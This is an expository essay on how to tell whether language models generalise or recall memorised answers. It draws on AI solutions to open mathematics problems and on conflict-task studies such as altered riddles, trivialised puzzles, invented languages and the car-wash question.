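The model started from an old idea, which obtains the directions in a grid by factorising Gaussian integers. These are numbers *a* + *b*i, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. For example, 3 + 4i, one of the slanting steps of length 5, equals (2 + i)². The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries create many more differences of length one. It used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to prove that suitable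 systems exist. According to OpenAI, algebraic number theorists knew these ideas well, but their consequences for distances in the plane came as a great surprise.

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* likewise describes the tools as familiar and their use in this field as apparently new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The number theorist Arul Shankar saw "original ingenious ideas" in the result. The two judgements are compatible if an original idea can be noticing that a tool from one field fits a problem in another. Nobody had told the model which known steps to combine, and experts had missed the combination for decades.

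Treating a solution to an open problem as evidence of generalisation assumes that the model had little human guidance. OpenAI says it ran a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems, without aiming it at the conjecture it disproved or building software to search through proof strategies. Even without such software, a model can search widely within its own reasoning. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman told Scientific American that AI systems can try all known methods and persist for longer than people without getting overwhelmed. Several experts said a proof of the conjecture would have been richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights that also help with other problems.

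### Three points that land in one place

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close enough together land in different places. The conjecture was that for polynomial maps, this guarantees that no two points anywhere land in the same place, so the whole map can be reversed.

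In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) writes out the map, whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. The table applies the map to two different points.

| Output | Formula | At (0, 0, −1/4) | At (1, −3/2, 13/2) |
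|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*) | −1/4 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 |
| Second | *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*) | 0 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 |
| Third | 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* | 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |

Both points map to (−1/4, 0, 0), as does a third, (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Anyone can check this in minutes, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle.

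Terence Tao explains why a solution that is so easy to check is still unlikely to be found by trying many candidates. The determinant of such a map could have about 1,300 coefficients besides its constant term, and all of them must be zero. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so the three formulas together have just 360. A blind search would almost certainly fail, though a search among maps with a special structure might not.

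Mathematicians found such a structure afterwards. In Tao's account, the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Three different pairs give the cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3), because any of its three factors could be the linear polynomial. But a slight change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so near any one pair it remains clear which root belongs to the linear factor. The map is therefore reversible locally but not as a whole. It has too many dimensions, so Tao restricts it to a three-dimensional slice. One type of slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao calls this a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

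This explanation uses classical ideas, but Tao does not trace the counterexample itself to any earlier work. His account shows how somebody could have constructed the map, but Fable may have found it differently. The human contribution is also unclear. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. This could describe anything from a single request to a long collaboration.

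Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, describes asking Claude about the conjecture a couple of days after the discovery. Claude replied that the problem was still open. This is weak evidence that the training data did not contain the counterexample, because Claude might have given the same answer after training on a single page with the solution and many that called the problem open.

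### A code that experts did not recognise

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns equations such as *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1, where the numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed limit *p*, like hours on a clock. If all the equations in a system can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by choosing a value for one variable and working out the others from it. This method fails when some equations conflict, because one bad equation spoils every value that depends on it. Khot conjectured that even when some assignment satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1 per cent is NP-hard for large enough *p*, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

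People had made substantial progress on this conjecture before AI did. In *2 to 2 Exposition*, Khot describes an earlier proof of a related conjecture as proving this one "half-way". To complete the proof, researchers needed a suitable code, which is a way of writing information redundantly so that a few spot checks reveal errors. Previous attempts used two known codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and got stuck.

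The proof in OpenAI's October release, which Lean has checked, uses a different code. Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, in *The Mathocalypse*. She called the code "completely new" and "bizarre", the product of "some crazy recursive construction", and stressed that it was neither the Long Code nor the short code, which were both already known. She also found many of the citations irrelevant, and complained that the paper mentioned earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results. The model's references therefore don't reliably show what it reused.

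Moshkovitz then spent weeks studying the proof with Khot and other specialists. Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026) includes the abstract of her later talk, which still identifies the innovation as a new code but calls it "Hadamard with a noise test". By then she could relate the code to a familiar one and place it in the outline that specialists already had for such proofs. The model supplied the code that completes this outline, which is better evidence of invention than the unit distance result, where the model applied existing theory in an unexpected place.

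OpenAI seems to have guided the model very little. The company says most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. With that much computation, the model could try many ideas but could not search exhaustively.

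A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by Dor Minzer, was close behind. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September. He and two doctoral students had proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, a few months earlier and were still writing it up. They posted a 95-page preprint three days later. As Huxiu notes, their proof also depends on a new code. The rumours came before the preprint, so OpenAI's model probably did not learn from it. But an important related result had existed unpublished for months.

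### Unpublished but not unknown

A dispute in biology shows why this matters. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude agents had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. The new system occurs in viruses that infect bacteria, and its function is unknown. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that about 950 agents analysed more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours.

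The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had studied the same system for four years. The team had not published its work but had often used Claude for it. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that he suspected Anthropic's discovery had drawn on this work. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that he called the two results "essentially the same finding". He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

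According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. This answers the suspicion about training but not the one about guidance. The agents may also have found the system independently, since two groups searching the same kind of DNA for unusual patterns may well find the same one. In that case, the agents' success would not have depended on memory. The agents' instructions would help to show which explanation is right.

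The finding was unpublished, but some of Claude's users knew about it and had discussed it with Claude. A search of the published literature would have found nothing, but that would not have shown that the answer was unknown to everyone who might have passed it on.

The same gap between finding a result and publishing it exists in mathematics, as the MIT team's proof shows, but its length varies by problem. Someone who found a short counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would have had every reason to publish it at once, whereas a laboratory may need years to work out what an enzyme does before it publishes anything.

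### Successes without a success rate

In September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the company's new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. To judge how good the model is at solving open problems, we also need to know how many it tried. Its success rate would be about 50 per cent if it tried 200, but about 1 per cent if it tried 10,000.

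The number of attempts at each problem matters too. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about a 95 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. The published proof would look the same as one from a model that succeeds every time. A new proof is still new if it took many attempts, but the number of attempts affects how well we should expect the model to do on the next problem.

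OpenAI has published some of the missing information. After one of its models solved the unit distance problem, it measured how often its models solved it with different amounts of computation. Because the problem was chosen after a success, the success rates are likely to be higher than on other problems. OpenAI's October release also includes statistics on the number of problems attempted. These give an overall success rate, but a list of the failures would be needed to show which kinds of problem the model cannot solve. Aaronson was surprised that the release did not include a proof of a conjecture he had made with Andris Ambainis, and assumed that OpenAI had tried to prove it. A startup proved the conjecture a few weeks later using an internal Claude model.

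Open problems also cannot be used to measure a generalisation gap. That would require solved problems of equal difficulty for comparison, and nobody can measure the difficulty of a problem that is still open. Researchers could instead compare a model's performance on theorems proved shortly before and shortly after its training cut-off, much as Zhang and colleagues matched new school problems to old ones.

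Success on open problems is also weak evidence of ability on everyday tasks. A proof checker can reject a thousand faulty proofs and keep the one that works, but someone who asks for a summary of a contract usually gets one answer and has no such checker. Even within mathematics, skill at finding proofs need not imply skill at explaining them. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed help from AI to read it.

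## Tasks where the familiar answer conflicts with the rule

Unlike an open problem, a conflict task has a familiar answer that a model can recall, but that answer is wrong for the question as written. Because the familiar association and the rule lead to different answers, the model's answer shows which one it followed, and evaluators don't have to search the training data or look inside the model.

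Psychologists have used the same idea since the 1930s in the Stroop task. A person sees the word "red" in blue ink and has to name the colour of the ink. The answer "blue" follows the instruction, whereas "red" comes from the habit of reading. If the ink were also red, the person would answer "red" either way, and we couldn't tell whether they had named the ink or read the word. Most benchmark questions resemble this matching version because their familiar answer is also correct.

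Base-9 sums and reordered alphabets create a conflict by replacing a rule. A test writer can also keep the rules and change a detail of a well-known question so that the usual answer is wrong.

### Sloman's two systems

In 1996 the psychologist Steven Sloman used such conflicts to argue that people have two reasoning systems, one that works by association and one that follows rules. His evidence was that a person can believe two contradictory answers at the same time. One of his examples was Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's Linda problem. Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement?

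In the Linda problem, between 80 and 90 per cent of people say that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. People who accept this argument may still feel that their original answer was right. Sloman attributed the original answer to association, since Linda's description resembles that of a feminist, and the corrected answer to a rule.

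Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) reply in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?* that two competing answers need not come from two systems. About 30 to 40 per cent of participants seem to read "Linda is a bank teller" as implying that she is not a feminist, and on that reading the popular answer breaks no rule. In other problems, each answer follows from a different formal theory, or from a different assumption about something the question leaves open. Gigerenzer and Regier also find the word "associative" too loose, and suggest using it only for inferences that shared features or closeness in time can account for.

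Their objection also applies to language models. A conflict task can show that a model gave the answer that usually goes with similar questions, but not that a separate associative system produced it. The test writer must first make sure that the familiar answer is not correct on another reasonable reading of the question.

### Believable conclusions and invalid arguments

Logic problems provide some of the oldest evidence of this conflict in people. Most people see that "all students read" and "some people who read are professors" do not imply that some students are professors. If the argument mentions essay writers in place of professors, many people call it valid, although its form is the same. Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

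In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), the preprint of the study with the corgi argument, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave newly written problems of this kind to people and five early language models, including GPT-3.5. People and all five models judged arguments more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one. On an easier task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", the content did not significantly affect accuracy for people or any of the models.

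The hardest task was a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over the D and the 7, because a 7 with a D on its back would break it. Most people choose the D and the 3, the two symbols the rule mentions. They do much better when the rule is that drinkers must be at least 21 and the cards show a beer, a soda, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old.

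Lampinen and colleagues again found similar patterns in people and models. The people did no better than chance overall, but the slowest 15 per cent of them beat chance with realistic rules, though not with arbitrary ones. All five models also did better with realistic rules, though for two of them the difference was only marginally significant. In an earlier study, even academic mathematicians solved the arbitrary version less than half the time. They certainly knew the logic it requires, so an error on such a problem does not prove that the solver lacks the logical rule.

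The researchers suggest two possible causes of the effect in models. The models may have copied people's mistakes from the training text. Or they may have learned, as people do, that believable statements are usually true. That assumption helps them predict ordinary text and misleads them only when a test writer makes the believable answer conflict with the rule.

### Riddles with the trick removed

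With riddles, unlike most questions, the familiar answer is not the obvious one. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The explanation is that Friday is the name of his horse. If the question is changed so that he leaves on Monday, the calendar alone explains it, but the question still looks like a riddle.

Fascendini and colleagues made 30 such pairs by changing a few words of riddles from the internet. They adapted the idea from the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who had shown image-reading models pictures resembling a classic optical illusion about the length of two lines. The lines in Ullman's pictures actually differed in length, but the models still reported an illusion.

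| Real riddle | Answer | Altered riddle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each | They are a grandfather, a father and a son | They catch four fish | There are four people |
| Three girls share one umbrella and stay dry | It is not raining | They have three umbrellas on a rainy walk | Each has an umbrella |
| A horse on a 5-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away | The other end of the rope is loose | The rope ties the horse to a post, and the food is 3 metres away | The food is within reach |
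| What lives on food and dies if it gets water? | Fire | What lives on food and thrives if it gets water? | A plant |

Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, without extended reasoning. The researchers asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They used another model to mark the responses, and its marks agreed well with those of a person who checked 240 of them. They also gave 100 adults six questions each, three real riddles and three altered ones, to answer on paper with no time limit.

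The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the models, the average of all nine, and the people. The last column gives the share of real riddles that a model could complete almost word for word from the opening.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Real riddles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
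| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 | 25 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | – |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles than on the real ones, while people did better. Treating the question as a trick accounted for 90.8 per cent of the models' errors on altered riddles. People made the opposite mistake, but less consistently. Taking the question literally accounted for 57.6 per cent of their errors on real riddles.

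The human score of 80.5 per cent shows that the altered questions were fair. It does not show that people resist a memorised answer better than models do, because the researchers excluded responses from anyone who already knew the riddle. Someone who has never heard the riddle about the cowboy's horse has no memorised answer to resist, so for that person the altered version is not a conflict task.

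#### Checking for memory

Fascendini and colleagues tested which riddles the models had memorised by giving them the first 40 per cent of the words of each real riddle and asking for the rest, word for word. All nine models could complete a well-known riddle about an echo, but there were others that none of them could complete.

The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. For each standard deviation of better recall, the odds of a right answer rose by 43 per cent on the original and fell by 24 per cent on the altered version. Starting from the average scores, accuracy would rise from 85 to about 89 per cent on the original and fall from 51 to about 44 per cent on the altered version.

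This reversal is the most informative result in the study. Memory of the original riddle explains why good recall was associated with higher scores on the original and lower scores on the altered version. If good recall were only a sign of a capable model or an easy riddle, scores should have been higher on both.

However, remembering the riddles did not always make a model fail the altered versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86 per cent of the altered ones, compared with 35 per cent for Claude. Gemini also solved 96 per cent of the real riddles, so it was not simply taking every question literally.

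Some items do not fully separate the familiar answer from the intended one. The main marking scheme accepted any logically possible answer. In the altered cowboy riddle, the familiar answer that the horse is named after a day therefore also counted as correct, because a horse with such a name can leave town on any other day. When the researchers accepted only the intended answers, the overall pattern was the same.

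### Famous puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 logic and mathematics puzzles, changing each as little as possible to make its answer obvious. They called the results "unpuzzles".

In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can all of them end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to match, two counts must reach zero together, which is possible only if they start a multiple of 3 apart. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

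The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. A solver can see this without reasoning about the differences between the colour counts.

All ten models did better on the hard puzzles than on the trivial ones. GPT-4o's score fell from 75.3 to 19.6 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 93.8 to 62.9 and OpenAI o3's from 87.6 to 74.2. The researchers also found that 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions contained material from the original puzzle. Of these, 31 reproduced the old solution almost exactly and gave a wrong answer.

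#### The same logic in new words

The models might have failed because they could not solve even the easy versions. As a control, Malek and colleagues took 64 of the unpuzzles and changed the setting and vocabulary but not the logic. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The table shows percentage accuracy on these 64.

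| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models in this comparison did better with the new words, so resemblance to the famous puzzle must have caused some of the failures. GPT-4o got about 12 more questions right, but o3 got only about three more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

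Even with the new wording, GPT-4o got almost half of these supposedly obvious questions wrong. It may have lacked the necessary skills, or it may have recognised the chameleon puzzle even though it was now about football fans, and applied the original argument. In the second case, the control would understate the effect of memory.

Correct answers can also rely on the original puzzle. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that the 47 chameleons could all end up the same colour, but it did so by testing the old impossibility argument on the new numbers. It found no contradiction and concluded that the change must be possible, but the absence of a contradiction in that argument does not prove this. The researchers found material from the original puzzle in 13 of GPT-4o's 19 correct answers and 6 of o1's 58.

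### When the right answer is unlikely text

A model can easily get a yes-or-no question right for the wrong reason. A correct answer is stronger evidence of generalisation when it is long and unlike anything in the training text. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, therefore described invented languages to models and asked the models to write in them without giving any examples.

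The title refers to a well-known description of language models as parrots that repeat statistical patterns. The researchers tested a strong version of this view, the claim that superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur near each other, explain everything the models do. They ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a Llama 3 model with no training beyond text prediction, and Qwen3 32B with and without extended reasoning.

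#### Using letters and only mentioning them

One set of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". A model might produce these pairs simply because the prompt contains them. To check this, the researchers gave the models the same list of pairs in two prompts, one for an ordinary English story and the other for a story in a language built from the pairs.

The rare pairs made up 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical English story and 57 per cent in its story in the new language. OLMo 2 and Qwen3 showed the same contrast. Seeing the list had a small effect on the English stories, but far too small to explain the stories in the new language. The Llama model hardly used the rare pairs in either language.

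In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb, marked with "-qw", after each main verb. Verbs that occur close together in English usually have related meanings, so text prediction favours a related verb. When the instructions stressed that the added verb should be unrelated, all the models chose verbs less similar to the main verbs.

#### Translating between invented languages

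The hardest tasks required translation from one invented system into another. In one, the ending "-qw" marks the past in the first language and the future in the second, and the present and future endings also change meaning. A translator who copies the endings gets every tense wrong. The task has about 15 such constraints, which also cover word order, possession and family relations.

All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, but so would a copy of the original sentence, because it shares many letters with the translation. A harder version removed this shortcut by using mostly digits and punctuation, so that the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 with extended reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o was next with 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama scored 0.

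Qwen3 with extended reasoning also produced some translations that matched the answer key exactly. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers, and found only one, a phrase about zero, in a few unrelated passages. Neither recall nor a lucky guess plausibly explains these exact matches. The model must have represented the rules in the prompt and applied them together, at least on those attempts.

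The failures are much less informative because, as Zimmerman and colleagues point out, their tests cannot distinguish a model that never represented a rule from one that represented it but could not produce the right symbols. OLMo 2 and Llama had followed simpler invented rules, so their scores of 0 do not show that they could not follow rules at all.

### Drive or walk?

A model can also succeed at a conflict task because a different habit happens to favour the right answer. In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five of 53 models tested soon afterwards answered correctly every time.

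Li and colleagues point out that a model would also answer "drive" if it treated driving as the safe choice in all such questions. Asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card can reveal the difference. A model that takes into account whether the car is needed should now recommend walking, while one that defaults to driving will still recommend driving.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions on this principle. In one version of each pair, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option. In the other, a small edit removes the requirement, for example by replacing a couch with a lamp that a person could carry. Human raters confirmed that each edit reversed the sensible choice. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of some of the ten models chose the option that meets the requirement.

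| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 |

A model that always chose the cautious option would score 100 in both columns, so the important figure is the difference between them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in the first column but only the fourth-largest difference. The raters' figures somewhat overstate their performance, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions.

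The models still had particular trouble when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. They respected this kind of requirement 73 per cent of the time on average when it applied, compared with at least 92 per cent for every other kind of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time.

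#### A preference that shifts with distance

The researchers measured how strongly each of seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. A model that treated having the car there as a strict condition should have preferred "drive" for the car wash at every distance.

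The preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for the car wash and the coffee shop. Mentioning the car wash lowered it by a roughly constant amount, which was too little to change six of the models' answers at 100 metres. GPT-OSS-120B did recommend driving, but mainly because it had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. If the test had included only the car-wash question, GPT-OSS-120B would have received full credit for noticing that the car must be there.

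### Why success counts for more than failure

Success under conflict is strong evidence that a model used the rule, because the association makes a different answer more likely. This holds only if the right answer is hard to guess, as in the translations, and the model gives the familiar answer when there is no conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the second condition by solving the real riddles as well as the altered ones. The GPT models that Wu and Xiao tested met it by using a symbol's usual meaning once the redefinition was removed.

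Success on these tasks shows only that the model followed the rule in cases like those tested. A model could have learned from many examples that altered riddles have literal answers. That habit would be useful, but it would not tell us how the model handles other kinds of conflict.

Failure is weaker evidence because it has several possible causes, one of which is that the model has no suitable rule. GPT-4o may have lacked one for the reworded unpuzzles, since it got many of them wrong even without the famous wording to mislead it.

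#### A rule that lost

A model may also have the relevant knowledge but fail to act on it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that could not work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request included numbers that could prompt a calculation. A model passed only if it pointed out the problem and did not go on to give a plan.

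The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed on 54.8 per cent of the items and GPT-5.5 on 45.5 per cent. These rates do not estimate how often the models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers kept the items that a strong model had failed during development. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but carried on regardless on 44 per cent of all items. When the researchers asked models that had failed in this way about the underlying fact, without the original task, the models could often supply it. In those cases they had the knowledge but failed to apply it, as the mathematicians did with Wason's cards.

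#### A guess that the question contains a slip

The familiar answer can also be sensible when the question appears to contain a mistake. Someone who knows the cowboy riddle may assume that "Monday" is a slip, especially when the question ends by asking how this is possible. Because the models were told to give one definitive answer, they had little opportunity to say if they had noticed the change.

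Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar objection, that it is statistically rational to look for a trick if nearly every question that looks like a riddle needs one. They reply that the models still did not check whether the question needed one. This is a good reply if a model overlooked the change, but not if it noticed the change and took it for an error, because then it did check. A prompt stating that the wording is deliberate would help separate the two cases.

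A model's assumption that the question contains a mistake cannot explain all the failures. When o1 applied the old chameleon argument, it used the new numbers, so it had not corrected them to the familiar ones, and the car-wash question contains nothing to correct.

### What extended reasoning changes

People need mental effort to resist a familiar answer. *Dual Processing in Reasoning* describes an experiment in which people judged arguments while also doing a second task. The extra load made their judgements worse when belief and logic conflicted, but not when belief suggested the right answer. Extended reasoning might therefore help models most with conflict tasks. But Jarrett (2016), in *Contra Kahneman, your mind’s fast and intuitive “System One” is capable of logic*, reports research in which people's fast, intuitive answers could also be logical, so a quick answer is not always based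 on association.

The clearest evidence that extended reasoning helps models comes from the translation into digits and punctuation, where Zimmerman and colleagues tested the same Qwen3 model with and without it. Qwen3 did far better than every other model when it used extended reasoning, but no better than GPT-4o when it didn't. Models trained for extended reasoning also did better on the unpuzzles, with 60 to 74 per cent correct against 18 to 49 per cent for the others, though these were different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Two of the reasoning models, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still gave the old solution to about a fifth of the unpuzzles.

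#### Prompts that ask for more steps

Instructions to reason in a particular way have had mixed results. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the car-wash question correctly in 20 attempts when given only the question. It was right 85 per cent of the time when it had to set out the situation, task, action and result, but only 30 per cent of the time when it was given details about the car and where it was parked. Stating the task first seems to have brought out the requirement that the car be at the car wash.

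*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the same instruction worked in all 100 attempts when used alone. Every response also mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model was not just defaulting to driving as the cautious answer. When the instruction was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, the success rate fell to between 0 and 30 per cent.

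Li and colleagues found that asking four models to think step by step barely helped across their 100 pairs, changing the difference between the two versions by about one percentage point at most. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions made it choose the cautious option more often even when the requirement did not apply. Jo's experiment could not have detected this side effect because it covered one question and had no version without the conflict.

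#### Later models

The riddle study ran without extended reasoning, so its scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 do not show what those models can do with it. In the most recent evidence, Wu and Xiao's rerun of the redefinition questions, GPT-6 Astra almost always followed the new meaning. However, those questions state the changed rule, whereas a model has to notice for itself that a riddle no longer contains a trick or that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. None of the riddle, puzzle and car-wash studies included GPT-6 Astra.

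## Evidence from what the training data contained

Conflict tasks can reveal memorisation without a search of the training data. Where that data is public, researchers can also check whether a model's accuracy on a task depends on how much related text the data contains. This is a dose-response test, in which the amount of related text is the dose and accuracy is the response. The reasoning comes from pharmacology, where a drug that causes an effect should usually cause a larger effect at a larger dose.

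Suppose the training text contains 47 + 35 = 82 a thousand times and 48 + 37 = 85 only twice. A model that has memorised sums should do better on the first, but a model that has learned to carry should do equally well on both.

Comparing whole tasks is much less informative than comparing items within a task. If the training data contains a million sums in base 10 and a few hundred in base 9, a model should do better in base 10 whether it memorised answers or learned the rule, because rules are also easier to learn from more examples. A correlation between training frequency and accuracy is therefore good evidence of memorisation only if the items need the same rule, are equally hard, and differ in how often each one appeared.

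### Setting the dose

Researchers who train a model themselves can control how often each text appears in its training data. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes a design in which excerpts from old books each appear between 1 and 128 times. The researchers first removed excerpts that a similar model already seemed to have learned. They then divided the rest into 12 groups that were about equally predictable, so that differences in recall between the groups should come from the repetition.

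Another test for memorisation is to remove a text from the training data and retrain the model. If the retrained model is worse at completing the text, the original model had probably memorised it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) applies this test to 50 short sequences from Wikipedia, each ending in a name. The names ranged from "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times in the data, to "Starlicide", which occurs once. The researchers removed only the sequence and left other mentions of the name, because they wanted to measure memory of the sequence. Each sequence required a separate training run, which would be far too expensive with a leading model.

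A count of related training text should include partial matches as well as exact copies. According to *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), the sequences that a model memorised word for word during further training shared many more short runs of text with the rest of the data than other sequences did.

### Counting related phrases

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, counted such matches in the Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia family of open models. They paired phrases from test questions with phrases of related meaning from the answers, then counted the documents that contained both. Dividing this count by the number of times the question phrase occurs gives a rough estimate of how strongly the training text links the two. For example, if "capital of Australia" occurs 1,000 times and 400 documents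 contain both it and "Canberra", the estimate is 0.4.

They compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models gave to the same answer phrases. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets of figures put the phrase pairs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They call a high correlation distributional memorisation.

| Task | Correlation with the training text | Change in larger models |
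|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Above 0.35 | Correlation rises |
| Exam questions that mainly need knowledge | Above 0.25 | Correlation falls |
| Exam questions that mainly need reasoning | Generally weaker | Correlation falls |
| Translation | Not significant | More phrase pairs that the training text never contained |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Not significant | The two orders disagree more |

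The contrast between facts and reasoning agrees with what Ruis and colleagues found by tracing influential documents. It also makes sense, because a model can't work out who won a particular race in 1936 from a general rule. Even for trivia, though, a rank correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the ranks (0.35² ≈ 0.12).

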